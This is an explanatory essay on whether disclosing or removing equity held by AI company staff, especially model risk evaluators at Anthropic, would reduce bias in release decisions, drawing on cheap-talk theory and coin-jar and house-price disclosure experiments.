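# Whether disclosing or removing employees' equity would improve AI companies' risk judgments

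## Who judges AI risk inside the companies, how they are paid, and what reformers propose

Companies that build the most capable AI models test new ones for dangerous abilities before releasing them. They might test whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, or whether it could break into a computer network on its own. They use the results to help decide whether to continue training the model, whether to release it, and with what safeguards. Nearly everyone involved in that decision, from the testers to the chief executive, holds equity in the company, meaning shares or rights to shares whose value rises and falls with the company's. If the company doesn't release the model, that equity will probably be worth less.

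This is a conflict of interest, in which a person's duty to judge well competes with something that person stands to gain or lose. Medicine and finance have long had such conflicts, and the two remedies that reformers propose for AI companies are familiar there. Disclosure means telling those who rely on a judgment what stake the judge has in it. Removal means ending the stake, for instance by paying employees in cash or having them sell or refuse shares. Either remedy might make people trust the judgments more, but whether it would also debias them, meaning reduce a systematic error, is a separate question. A remedy that raised trust without reducing the error could do harm.

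### Who makes the judgments

A risk judgment is an estimate of how dangerous a model or a course of action is, or a decision based on such an estimate. The estimates come mostly from technical staff, including people who design tests, "red-teamers" who attack the model to see what they can get it to do, and researchers who study whether it behaves as its makers intend. Executives use the estimates to make decisions, and a board of directors oversees the executives. Here, a risk evaluator means anyone in a company whose estimate feeds into the decision to train or release a model. This includes leaders, because even testers who own no shares give their results to a chief executive who owns many.

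Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, faces one such judgment under its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of self-imposed rules that call for stronger precautions when its models reach certain thresholds. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reported that on November 2, 2026, the company told prospective shareholders it might soon meet the policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", which would trigger extra safety rules. To decide whether it has, someone must estimate how fast the company's research would have gone without AI and then judge whether the difference is dramatic. Reasonable people could disagree about both, which leaves a lot of room for an equity stake to influence the answer.

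Anthropic has already tried a form of equity removal at the top of its governance structure. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in October before selling shares to the public, describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust that has "financially disinterested trustees" and can elect a majority of the board. The trust votes through a single share that carries no right to profits. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, listed the four trustees at the time: a global-health executive, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist.

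These trustees are several steps removed from the test results, however. They choose the directors, who oversee the executives, who in turn hear from evaluators. Two of the co-founders, Dario and Daniela Amodei, are directors, senior executives and very large shareholders. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the filing that the founders and employees, who have a financial stake, can together overrule the trustees, who have none. He also concluded that the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety.

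### How equity pay works

Companies usually grant employees equity as stock options or restricted stock units. A stock option is the right to buy a share later at a price set when the option is granted, called the exercise price. The holder gains the difference if the share is then worth more than that price, and can let the option lapse if it is worth less. A restricted stock unit is a promise to give the employee a share for free once certain conditions are met.

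Employees usually have to stay at a company for a set time before the equity they were promised becomes theirs. This process, called vesting, commonly takes about four years in American technology companies, and someone who leaves halfway normally forfeits the unvested part. An evaluator who resigns in protest or is fired for being difficult can therefore lose money even if the share price doesn't change.

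Vested shares in a private company are hard to sell because they have no public market. Companies sometimes let staff sell some to outside investors, and Anthropic employees did so before the company's initial public offering (IPO), according to *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*. Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026, at $83 a share. Fore (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth* that employees other than the founders could sell up to 10 percent of their stock on the first trading day and another 35 percent after the company announces its 2026 earnings. An employee who evaluates a model this winter therefore still has most of their stake.

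At the IPO price of $83 a share, Anthropic employees' stock options and restricted stock units were worth $232.5 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026). That is an average of $43.9 million for each of roughly 5,300 employees, before taxes and about $5.2 billion in total exercise costs. The article reports that Anthropic's final prospectus lists about 1.77 billion shares under option, at an average exercise price of $2.91, and 1.03 billion restricted stock units. The restricted stock units, worth about $85 billion, had not yet vested.

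The average is a poor guide to what any one employee holds, because early staff hold far more than recent arrivals. Anthropic has published totals but not how they are divided among workers. In *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, Cameron (2026) reported an outside estimate that up to 2,800 employees hold more than $10 million and 600 of them more than $100 million. Fore gave a lower count of at least 400 for the group above $100 million.

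The share of annual pay that comes as equity is harder to determine. Kabir (2026), in *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, calculated an average compensation cost of $106,920 per employee per month in the third quarter of 2026, or nearly $1.3 million a year, but did not split it between cash and shares. The best-known figure for the split is informal. In 2024, a participant in an online discussion of the issue put the pay of mid-level engineers and researchers at the large AI companies at $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two thirds of it in equity.

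A halted release could hurt the holders of all this equity because the company would lose the revenue the model would have earned, and customers might move to a rival. The company would also still have to meet its spending commitments, which Rijo put at about $895 billion for Anthropic, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure. Anthropic has warned investors that safety measures may slow its progress against competitors and affect its revenue growth, as EconoTimes noted. Equity also gives its holders some reason for caution, because a disaster caused by a model would sharply lower the share price. But a share cannot fall below zero, and people who own no shares would suffer most of the harm from a catastrophe.

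Nobody knows how far a cancelled release would move the share price. For comparison, Anthropic's shares fell 13 percent on their first day, from $111.50 at the opening trade to $97.17 at the close. A 10 percent fall from the offering price would reduce the average employee holding by about $4.4 million, which is more than three years of average compensation.

That overstates the pressure on a junior tester, whose report will rarely settle the matter. A rough measure of what a warning costs the person who gives it is

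expected cost = value of holding × fractional fall in price if the company halts × chance that the warning causes the halt.

A tester with $10 million in equity and a one-in-a-hundred chance of being decisive faces an expected cost of $10,000 if the equity would fall by 10 percent. For a co-founder with $19.9 billion, which is Fore's figure for each of the seven at the offering price, and an even chance of being decisive, the expected cost of the same fall is about $1 billion. These chances are invented, but under most other choices the conflict, on this measure, would still lie overwhelmingly with the leadership. The measure leaves out penalties for speaking up that do not depend on the outcome, such as dismissal before vesting, and these may well weigh more on junior people.

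### Cash instead of shares

The best-known proposal for removal is *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity*, a four-paragraph post from September 2024 on the discussion forum LessWrong. It warns that even if making AI safe turns out to be easy, companies may fail at the basics. Nearly all their staff, including those who decide whether new models are safe to build and release, receive much of their pay in equity, which would probably lose value if the company stopped building and releasing models. Roughly everyone whose job is to sound the alarm would therefore risk a personal fortune by doing it. The post argues that companies could avoid this by paying those people in cash.

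One reader of the post calculated that replacing equity with cash would cost about $600 million a year, assuming a thousand engineers who each get about $600,000 a year in equity. Others replied that only a small fraction of staff work on evaluations. At the same rate, replacing equity for a hundred evaluators would cost $60 million a year. One reader added that OpenAI, which was then reportedly losing $5 billion a year, could almost certainly raise the full $600 million if it wanted to.

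Money is even less of an obstacle now, at least for Anthropic. If it had 200 evaluators and had to pay their entire average compensation in new cash, as though they currently received none, the cost would be about $257 million a year. That is 0.2 percent of the $131 billion that Mowshowitz counted as cash on hand before the IPO.

Existing holdings are a bigger difficulty, which the post does not address. The average employee holds $43.9 million in equity, about 34 years of average compensation, so switching future pay to cash would barely reduce the stake. To remove current evaluators' stakes, a company would have to let them sell before their colleagues and convert their unvested units into a fixed sum. Otherwise, it would have to fill the jobs with newcomers, who know the models less well.

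Evaluators might also refuse. A share that the average option holder can buy for $2.91 sold for $83 in the IPO, and no cash salary would have matched that. People who expect another such rise will want a premium to give it up, or will prefer a different job in the company. Participants in the discussion foresaw something like this. A company would have to define exactly who counts as an evaluator, one of them pointed out, and moving in and out of the role would become harder. (That reader thought the definition worth having anyway.)

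Some reformers wanted to go further. One suggested that ideally no technical, policy or strategy employee would hold ordinary equity, and proposed "windfall equity" that pays out only if AI turns out to be safe and hugely beneficial. Another proposed paying evaluators nothing until events proved them right, and then giving them a huge prize. The obvious objection was that few competent people could afford to take the job. There was also an objection of principle, that a warning carries more weight when the person giving it stands to lose by it.

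### Announcing the stake, or promising it away

Disclosing equity is much less demanding than giving it up. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. When he began exploring work on AI safety standards, he wrote that he regularly opened meetings by mentioning this connection if he was unsure the other person knew. He also said that 80 percent of her Anthropic equity was pledged to charity, though not in a legally binding way, and that no pledge covered her equity in OpenAI, a former employer.

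Karnofsky treated the announcement as only a partial answer. He planned to discuss the conflict before taking any formal role, and acknowledged that he might end up advising without formal powers or staying out of the field. He also noted that much of the advice on standards would come from AI company employees, whose conflict was more direct than his, and he did not think they could be excluded for it. This is a fair practical argument for disclosure, because people with a stake in frontier models hold much of the knowledge about them, and disclosure lets them keep sharing it.

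All seven Anthropic co-founders have now made the pledge that Karnofsky mentioned, each promising 80 percent of their equity to philanthropic causes. *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) valued the promised shares at $79.4 billion using the last private price; at the offering price, they are worth about $112 billion. Anthropic calls the pledges voluntary and revocable, and has not specified their timing or recipients. The company also matches ordinary employees' gifts through a program that, according to Rijo, produced $2.0 billion of non-cash charges in a single quarter.

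A pledge is a weaker remedy for biased judgment than it looks. A founder who keeps the promise in full still has about $4 billion that depends on the share price. Giving away the other 80 percent removes most of the private luxury a rising price could buy, but the founder still has a reason to want the price to rise, since that would mean more money for causes the founder has chosen and presumably cares about. A pledge also does not reduce the founders' control, because each can give away 98 percent of their shares and keep a say in casting the founders' special share, which carries 50.1 percent of the general shareholder vote.

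### Belief, report, decision and reliance

A remedy could improve four different things: a tester's judgment, the report to management, the executives' decision, and an outside official's interpretation of the report. Much of the disagreement about equity comes from confusing them. Suppose a tester with no financial stake would estimate a 10 percent chance that a model gives serious help to a weapon-maker. With shares, the same tester reads the same results a little more favorably and estimates 6 percent. The report to management then gives the figure as 4 percent. Executives who would have held back the model at anything above 5 percent release it. An official outside the company reads the 4 percent figure and has to decide how to interpret it.

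Cash pay is meant to change both what the tester believes and what the tester reports. It might correct the report but not the belief, if the tester's favorable reading came from loyalty to colleagues or pride in the work rather than from the shares. An honest estimate of 10 percent doesn't guarantee a better decision either, because executives with equity of their own can find reasons to move the threshold. Disclosure most directly affects how much officials rely on the report. An official who learns of the shares may double the tester's estimate from 4 percent to 8 and land closer to the truth, or may reject a report that was sound. Only evidence can settle whether having to disclose also changes what the tester writes, and in which direction.

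That evidence often bears on only one of the four. An experiment that records what advisers tell their clients measures reports, not the advisers' private beliefs. A study of how patients react when they learn about payments to their doctor measures reliance, and could find that patients are properly wary even if the doctor's prescriptions don't change.

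## What theory predicts if a financial stake is disclosed or removed

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced the model that economists still start from when they study advice from someone with an interest in the outcome. A sender who knows something that a receiver doesn't sends a message about it, and the receiver then makes a decision that affects them both. There is no direct penalty for lying, so economists call this "cheap talk". The receiver knows exactly what the sender wants, which is why Cain's dissertation on disclosure, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, treats the theory as a description of a fully disclosed conflict of interest. The theory predicts how good advice can get when a stake is disclosed but not removed.

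### A known stake makes advice vague

Jiang (2025) works through the simplest case in *Module 4*, a set of lecture notes, and it translates easily to AI. Suppose the safety of a new AI model is a number between 0 (most dangerous) and 1 (safest), with every value equally likely before testing. An evaluator learns the number and reports to an official, who then estimates it. The official wants the estimate to be right, but the evaluator wants it to be too high by a fixed amount, b, which measures the conflict of interest in the same units as safety. Each person's loss is the square of the distance between the actual estimate and the one they wanted.

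The evaluator would not keep reporting the exact number honestly. If the official believed exact reports, the evaluator would add b to the true number. The official would expect this and subtract b, so the evaluator would add 2b, and so on. In the stable outcome, reports are vaguer: the evaluator in effect reports only which of several ranges the number falls in, and the official uses the middle of that range as the estimate. The evaluator doesn't claim the next range up because its middle is too far above even the estimate the evaluator wants.

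At the boundary between two ranges, the evaluator must be indifferent between them. This makes each range wider than the one below it by 4b. The ranges have to fit between 0 and 1, so the number of distinct messages can be at most N, the largest whole number for which

2N(N − 1)b < 1.

If b = 1/20, the left-hand side is 0.6 with three messages and 1.2 with four, so three is the maximum. The cut points are about 0.13 and 0.47, and the official's three possible estimates are 0.07, 0.30 and 0.73. An evaluator who sees a true value of 0.47 wants the official to estimate 0.52, which is equally far from 0.30 and 0.73.

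The lowest range is narrow and the highest covers more than half the scale, so a warning is fairly precise but an assurance of safety gives little information. Jiang notes a similar asymmetry in Morgan and Stocken (2003), where stock analysts can in some circumstances credibly convey bad news but not good news.

An official who knows b is not misled on average, because each estimate is the true average for its range. But the detail within each range is lost. The average squared error that remains is

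1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3.

The square root of this gives a typical error on the safety scale:

| Conflict (b) | Distinct messages | Typical error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1/4 or more | 1 | 0.29 |
| 1/10 | 2 | 0.18 |
| 1/20 | 3 | 0.13 |
| 1/40 | 4 | 0.09 |
| 0 | unlimited | 0 |

With one message, the official learns nothing. These are also best cases, since the theory allows outcomes with fewer messages, including one where the official ignores everything. Once the official knows b, only a smaller b can restore the lost detail, which favors removing the stake. Partial removal also helps. Halving the conflict from 1/20 to 1/40 cuts the typical error by more than a quarter. The vagueness hurts the evaluator as much as the official, so evaluators also have some reason to want the conflict gone.

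An official who had never heard of the stake would make smaller errors than one who knew about it. With b = 1/20, the evaluator would report the true number plus 0.05, the official would believe it, and the estimate would be off by 0.05 instead of a typical 0.13. But all of the errors would make AI models look too safe, which may matter more for a release decision than the size of the errors. Few officials, however, are unaware that technology companies pay their staff partly in equity.

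### When disclosure makes advice worse

It is more realistic to assume that officials are unsure about the stake, and disclosure can hurt them in that case too. Li and Madarasz (2008), in *When mandatory disclosure hurts*, compared forcing experts to reveal their bias with letting them hide it. In many scenarios, both the expert and the listener did better when the bias stayed hidden. This is clearest when the listener doesn't know the direction of the bias and the bias is not too large.

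This can happen, for example, if b is 1/4 on the same scale and the evaluator is equally likely to want the estimate too high or too low. If the official knows which, no message is informative. If the official doesn't know, two messages can be. An evaluator who leans toward release says "safe" whenever the true number is above 0.25, while one who leans toward caution says it only above 0.75. The official can't tell them apart, but because the evaluator may be a cautious one, "safe" is still evidence of a higher number. The official estimates 0.69 on hearing "safe" and 0.31 on hearing "dangerous". The typical error is 0.22, compared with 0.29 under disclosure.

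At AI companies, equity pushes everyone who holds it toward release, and officials know that employees hold it. But some evaluators took the job because they fear AI, and their standing in their field may depend on the danger being real. An official reading an unsigned report may not know whether its author leans toward release or caution. Publishing the author's shareholdings would show the official only the author's financial motive.

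Li and Liu (2022), in *Mandatory disclosure of conflicts of interest*, a preliminary draft, reached a related result for experts who can withhold what they know but can't lie. An expert may also be silent because they learned nothing. If the listener knows that the expert is biased toward good news, the listener assumes that silence hides bad news, which is a mistake when the expert has nothing to report. Li and Liu showed that disclosing the bias hurts when it is small and the expert is unlikely to be informed, and helps otherwise. The harm can arise even if all experts lean the same way. For AI, this would mean that disclosing a tester's modest holding could make an inconclusive test look like a concealed danger. This is much less of a worry for a well-informed chief executive with billions at stake.

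Other models predict that secrecy about an expert's bias makes advice worse. Chung and Harbaugh, in *Biased Recommendations from Biased and Unbiased Experts*, consider an expert who recommends one of two options and earns nothing if the listener chooses neither. In the version where lying carries no penalty, if it is common knowledge that one option pays the expert 1.5 times as much and the two are otherwise equal, the expert falsely recommends the lucrative option half the time when the other is better. The listener therefore accepts that recommendation only two thirds as often as the other. If the listener isn't sure whether the expert is biased, biased experts lie even more, and unbiased experts start recommending the opposite option, even when it is worse, because that recommendation is more credible. Similarly, an evaluator with no shares might exaggerate a danger to avoid seeming biased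 toward the company, and disclosure would remove the need to do so.

None of these models shows whether disclosure helps or harms in general. The results in which disclosure does harm mostly depend on small biases and real uncertainty about the expert, so they apply better to junior testers than to founders.

### When the evaluator believes the favorable estimate

In all of these models, an expert knows the truth and decides what to say about it. But owning shares may also change how a tester interprets the evidence. A tester who engages in motivated reasoning, weighing evidence to reach a conclusion they want, can sincerely report a low risk.

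A sincere tester's error is in one way easier to correct, because the tester doesn't change their reports when readers second-guess them. A reader who knew the size of the error could adjust for it and lose no detail.

Disclosure shows readers the size of an employee's stake, but not the size of the error in the employee's risk estimate. Suppose three testers each hold $10 million in shares and underestimate a risk by 0, 3 and 6 percentage points respectively. Even if readers knew that the average error was 3 points, adding 3 points to every estimate would correct only the second. And if a tester stopped testing early because the first results looked good, readers could not recover the missing data by adjusting the estimate.

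Cain gives three conditions for disclosure to work. Recipients must be able to estimate how much the conflict influenced the adviser, they must be able to correct for it, and the disclosure must not have harmful effects that they fail to correct. To meet just the first, a recipient would want to know how firmly the adviser holds to professional norms, how tempting the adviser finds the money, and how such temptations distort judgment. Cain argues that most people get the last of these wrong because they picture deliberate corruption, when the bias is more often unintentional. A recipient who believes a tester is honest may therefore not adjust for the tester's stake. The third condition can fail if disclosure leads advisers to exaggerate, either strategically or through moral licensing.

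When the bias is sincere, the main theoretical advantage of removing a stake over disclosing it is that nobody needs to know how large the error was. But removing the stake can only eliminate the part of the error that the money caused.

Loyalty to colleagues and to the company's mission may cause some of the rest. A commenter on the LessWrong post *irresponsible companies can be made of responsible employees* observed that AI company employees often think their company's survival makes the world safer, because a leading company can push for good policies and show that safety measures are cheap. Someone who believes this will want the next release to succeed even if they own no shares. The commenter wasn't sure the reasoning was wrong, but found it worrying that people at so many companies believed it about their own.

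Self-selection is another possible cause, because people who think the work is dangerous are more likely to refuse a job or leave it. Suppose ten equally able researchers estimate the chance of a disaster at 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 20 percent, for an average of 11 percent. If the three most worried refuse to join the company, the average among those who join is 8 percent, even though nobody has reasoned badly or changed their mind.

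Van den Steen (2010), in *On the origin of shared beliefs (and corporate culture)*, showed theoretically how a firm's employees come to share beliefs, often without the firm intending it, as the firm screens applicants, applicants self-select, and managers direct what everyone learns. The effect is stronger among more important employees, which is a problem if they are the ones judging the risks. In the LessWrong discussion, an OpenAI employee said that many people worried about extinction from AI refuse to join the company, and that those who care a lot often leave because of stress. The employee also thought most staff had no strong beliefs about where their work was heading, so self-selection may shape the company as a whole less than it shapes the group who think hard about risk.

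An invented example shows what disclosing or removing equity would leave uncorrected. Suppose impartial experts would put the chance that a model is dangerous at 20 percent, while the company's evaluators sincerely put it at 8 percent. Suppose also that money accounts for 5 points of the 12-point gap, group loyalty for 3 and self-selection for 4.

| Remedy | Evaluators' report | Reader's estimate | Points still missing |
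| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None, and the reader makes no adjustment | 8% | 8% | 12 |
| Disclosure, and the reader adds 2 points | 8% | 10% | 10 |
| Disclosure, and the reader adds exactly 5 points | 8% | 13% | 7 |
| Complete removal of the stake | 13% | 13% | 7 |

Perfectly interpreted disclosure and complete removal both leave the reader's estimate 7 points too low. Removal doesn't depend on the reader's skill at interpreting a disclosure, and it also improves the estimate that executives inside the company see. Its danger is that a reader may take cash pay as proof of impartiality and stop looking for the causes of the remaining 7-point error.

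Real errors wouldn't separate this neatly by cause. Owning part of a company probably strengthens loyalty to it, so removing the shares might also reduce errors caused by loyalty. The hope of getting rich is also one reason optimists join, and cash pay might attract a different mix of people over several years. These effects would make removal work better than the table suggests. But Chung and Harbaugh found that even experts who gain equally from either recommendation tend to pander by recommending whatever the listener already favors. A cash-paid evaluator whose boss is keen to release a model could face the same temptation.

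### Whether an alarm should cost the person who raises it

Removing evaluators' equity might also make their warnings less convincing. In the discussion of the original proposal to pay evaluators in cash, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt gave the best objection he knew of. If evaluators hold as much equity as everyone else, an alarm that could shut the company down is a costly signal, meaning that it is more believable because they stand to lose money by raising it. He added that colleagues are more likely to respect a painful decision from someone they see as one of their own. Special pay could mark evaluators as members of a rival "AI safety" tribe.

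Another participant replied that this is backwards, arguing that an evaluator should estimate the risk objectively and the company should then take actions it has fixed in advance. If the outcome depends on how loyal the evaluator seems or how much the warning cost them, they said, risk management has already failed. Greenblatt agreed, but he didn't expect companies to manage risk that well, and he thought it somewhat tricky to fix the right actions in advance. He thought much depended on whether the bigger problem was evaluators failing to raise the alarm or the company failing to heed it. If he were confident that every evaluator was incorruptible and altruistic, he would have found the case for equity pretty good. Given what he knew of the companies, he concluded that they should ideally pay risk evaluators in cash.

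Some theory supports the objection. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, built on Randall Calvert's 1985 model of political advice and argued that an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser can alert a leader to dangers that a neutral adviser's can't. For example, a leader who hears a known hawk oppose a war has reason to think the plan is flawed. Kartik (2005), in *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money*, showed that senders in Crawford and Sobel's model can credibly communicate more if they can also destroy some of their own money when they send a message.

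Some invented numbers help to test how much this is worth. Suppose 20 percent of new AI models are dangerous. A cash-paid evaluator raises the alarm for 80 percent of the dangerous ones and 20 percent of the safe ones. An equity holder is more reluctant, and does so for 50 percent of the dangerous ones and 2 percent of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 models:

| | Cash-paid evaluator | Equity holder |
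| --- | --- | --- |
| Alarms for the 200 dangerous models | 160 | 100 |
| Alarms for the 800 safe models | 160 | 16 |
| Chance of danger after an alarm | 50% | 86% |
| Chance of danger after silence | 6% | 11% |

Greenblatt is right to object that a warning from the equity holder is much more convincing than one from the cash-paid evaluator. But the absence of a warning is more reassuring from the cash-paid evaluator, who misses 40 dangerous models where the equity holder misses 100.

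Whether the cash-paid evaluator or the equity holder is better depends on how the company responds. If it halts a release after every alarm, the cash-paid evaluator stops 60 more dangerous models but also causes 144 more needless halts. That trade is worthwhile if releasing a dangerous model is more than 2.4 times as bad as needlessly halting a safe one. When the danger is a catastrophe, the ratio is surely far higher. But a company that halts only when it thinks danger is at least 60 percent likely would ignore all of the cash-paid evaluator's alarms and release all 200 dangerous models, while the equity holder's alarms would lead it to stop 100. A company that releases only when it thinks the risk is below 10 percent could never release a model on the strength of the equity holder's all-clear, so it would do better with the cash-paid evaluator.

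The costly-signal argument is therefore strongest for companies that are reluctant to listen and weakest for those that take small chances of disaster seriously. The numbers also slightly overstate the case for equity. They are based on an equity holder who is better at telling dangerous models from safe ones, but a stake may only make the same person demand more evidence before speaking. Under a standard bell-curve model of such judgments, a cash-paid evaluator who became reluctant enough to catch only 50 percent of dangerous models would still raise false alarms for about 5 percent of safe ones. An alarm would then imply a 73 percent chance of danger instead of 86 percent.

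A company could recover some of the lost credibility by asking evaluators for probabilities instead of a yes-or-no alarm. When the cash-paid evaluator raises an alarm, the probability of danger averages 50 percent because the alarms include both strong and weak warnings. An evaluator with no conflict has no reason to hide which warnings are strong, so executives could act on those and investigate the others.

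Raising an alarm also costs most evaluators less than it seems to. The tester with $10 million in equity discussed earlier would lose an expected $10,000, which is unlikely to impress a skeptical executive. A founder would stand to lose a great deal more and would be more persuasive as a result, but founders are mostly the people whom evaluators need to persuade. Colleagues and officials also have to know what an alarm cost before they can give it extra weight, so anyone who wants evaluators to keep their equity because it makes their alarms more credible should also want them to disclose it.

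## Experiments on how disclosure changes the person who discloses

Cain gave two reasons to expect people to give less careful advice when they have to disclose a financial stake, though they might instead take more care for fear that others will otherwise dismiss their advice. One reason is strategic exaggeration, which means overstating advice because one expects the recipient to discount it. The other is moral licensing, which means feeling freer to serve oneself after doing something proper, such as giving a warning. Moral licensing cannot occur in Crawford and Sobel's theory, because its senders care only about their own payoffs and so have no guilt to relieve. Most real advisers feel bad about misleading people, so disclosure could make them behave worse than the theory predicts.

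Psychologists and economists have tested how disclosure affects the discloser mostly with guessing games. An adviser who knows a lot about some quantity helps a recipient who knows little to guess it, and the adviser earns more if the guess is too high. An AI company's evaluator who holds shares is in a similar position. But the players in these games weren't judging AI models, and most were students or local volunteers playing for a few dollars.

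### The coin-jar experiment

Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore published the best-known of these experiments in 2005. They made each of 147 Carnegie Mellon undergraduates an adviser or a recipient. The task was to estimate the value of the coins in six jars, which held between $10.01 and $27.06 and averaged $18.16. Advisers examined each jar closely, knew that it held between $10 and $30, and sent a written suggestion to a recipient, who saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away. Recipients could earn up to $5 for an accurate estimate.

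Some advisers also earned more when the recipient was accurate, and the recipients knew this. The other advisers had a conflict of interest because they earned more, up to $5.50, the further the recipient overestimated the jar's value. Half of these advisers' recipients read a note explaining the adviser's incentive, printed in large bold type under the suggestion, and the other half learned nothing about it. After writing their suggestions, all advisers privately estimated the jar's value and earned up to $2 for accuracy. The difference between the suggestion and the private estimate shows how far the advice departed from what the adviser believed.

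| Average | Aligned pay | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Distance between suggestion and recipient's estimate | $3.61 | $5.17 | $7.64 |
| Recipient's estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of recipient's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

The conflict raised the average suggestion by $3.68, and disclosing it raised the average by another $4.00. Recipients discounted the advice by only $2.47 more when they knew about the conflict. Even that increase may have been due to chance, which would produce one as large about one time in nine. Their errors grew by $1.55, which was unlikely to be due to chance.

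Disclosure raised advisers' private estimates by only 16 cents, compared with $4.00 for their suggestions. The experiment is therefore good evidence that disclosure can distort advisers' reports, but it gives almost no sign that disclosure distorts their beliefs. The conflict itself may have had a small effect on beliefs, because advisers with a hidden conflict privately valued the jars $1.17 higher than advisers with aligned pay. That difference was not statistically significant, but with fewer than 25 advisers in each condition, a real shift of a dollar or two could easily have gone undetected. Cain suggests that some advisers may have half-persuaded themselves to feel less guilty.

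The experiment was also flawed because nearly everyone underestimated the jars' value, so inflated advice was often closer to the truth by accident. With disclosure, recipients' average estimate of $18.14 was almost exactly right. They still did worse individually because their estimates were more scattered, some far too high and others far too low. That scatter matters more than the average to an official who relies on a single evaluator's report.

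### House prices, and a replication

Cain and the same colleagues fixed this flaw in a second study with 261 people. Participants estimated the sale prices of four houses near the university that had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers had better information, including the prices of comparable homes, and each advised the same recipient on all four houses. Advisers who had to disclose wrote by hand that their pay depended on how high the recipient's estimate was.

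Advisers with aligned pay suggested about $204,000, whether or not they disclosed it. Advisers with a conflict of interest suggested $236,138 on average when the conflict was hidden and $255,394 when it was disclosed. This time, recipients discounted disclosed advice significantly more, but the extra discount was about $14,000, less than the extra $19,000 of exaggeration. Recipients earned $0.87 per house when the conflict was disclosed and $1.37 when it was hidden.

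Private estimates differed even less between groups than in the first study. All four groups of advisers privately valued the houses at between $200,500 and $204,000 on average. Advisers with a disclosed conflict typically wrote down a figure more than $50,000 higher than the one they believed.

Sunita Sah, who studies conflicts of interest, repeated the house-price study in 2019. Advisers again gave more biased advice when they had to disclose. She found that disclosure had little or no effect on recipients' estimates or accuracy, but it did cost recipients money when she pooled the new results with the original ones. The effect on advisers is therefore better established than the harm to recipients.

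The tester in an earlier example privately put a risk at 6 percent and reported 4 percent. Disclosure more than doubled the gap between belief and report in the coin-jar study and widened it by about two thirds in the house-price study. If publishing the tester's shareholding had the same effect, the tester would report about 2 or 3 percent. An official who doubled that figure to allow for the shares would get roughly 3 to 5 percent, which is hardly better than accepting the original 4 percent and still far below the 10 percent that an impartial tester would have given.

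Disclosure would probably have a smaller effect at AI companies than in the experiments. Recipients in the experiments who were not told about a conflict had little reason to suspect one, whereas officials already know that AI company employees hold shares. Publishing the exact amounts would therefore create less new skepticism for an evaluator to overcome. It would also be further removed from the advice than a warning handwritten directly beneath it, and might relieve less guilt.

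### Exaggeration or license

If evaluators exaggerate strategically, they will do so only when they expect readers to discount their estimates, but if disclosure gives them moral license, they may bias their reports even when nobody reads it.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, argued that strategic exaggeration and moral licensing can each make advice more biased after disclosure. Part of their evidence for moral licensing was that advisers judged biased advice to be less wrong when the recipient knew about the conflict of interest. But Ismayilov and Potters (2013), in *Disclosing advisor's interests neither hurts nor helps*, looked for both mechanisms and found neither. Their advisers did not expect recipients to react drastically to a disclosure, so they had little strategic reason to exaggerate. Nor did they consider deception more acceptable after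 disclosing. Deceptive advice and mistrust were both as common with disclosure as without it.

A later experiment, in which 54 advisers gave clients financial advice, also found no sign of strategic exaggeration or moral licensing. Disclosing a conflict hurt the adviser and not the client, as advocates of disclosure would hope. These null results make it hard to claim that the backfire happens generally. They may also apply well to AI companies, if evaluators expect officials not to care that one more technology employee owns stock.

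Recent work has studied moral licensing outside the setting of advice. *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect*, a 2025 meta-analysis, predicted that the effect would be larger when other people are watching, and concluded that its strength depends on whether they are. In *Private and Public Spheres and Prosociality*, Hong, Tirole and Zhang (2025) modeled how people behave when some of their conduct is public and some is private, and confirmed the model's predictions in a laboratory experiment designed to isolate moral licensing. They studied generous behavior in general, but AI evaluation also combines public and private conduct, since everyone could see an evaluator's published shareholding but hardly anyone could see how the evaluator interpreted an ambiguous test result.

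### Reputation, punishment and professional norms

In the coin-jar study, advisers faced no consequences for bad advice. They were anonymous, recipients could not refuse to play, and a recipient might never hear from the same adviser again. Several researchers have tested whether disclosure works better when advisers have more to lose.

Koch and Schmidt (2010), in *Disclosing conflicts of interest*, reproduced the backfire but found that it shrank or even reversed as participants gained experience and could build reputations. In an earlier version, *Disclosing conflict of interest* (2006), they suggested that the backfire might be an artifact of using inexperienced subjects, and so less relevant to professional auditors. They also found that disclosure interfered with building reputations. An adviser who behaves well despite an undisclosed conflict of interest may earn trust more easily than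 one whose every suggestion carries a warning.

Reputation did not make disclosure effective in a later experiment, reported in *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (Deck and Tracy, 2020). In the experiment, 72 people played 29 rounds in which advisers estimated the values of two jars of coins. Advisers earned 75 cents whenever a recipient chose to consult them and another 50 cents if that recipient then picked jar A. Recipients rated advisers from one to five stars, and other recipients saw the average rating before choosing whom to consult. Each additional star over a rival raised an adviser's chance of selection by about 32 percentage points, so advisers had reason to protect their ratings.

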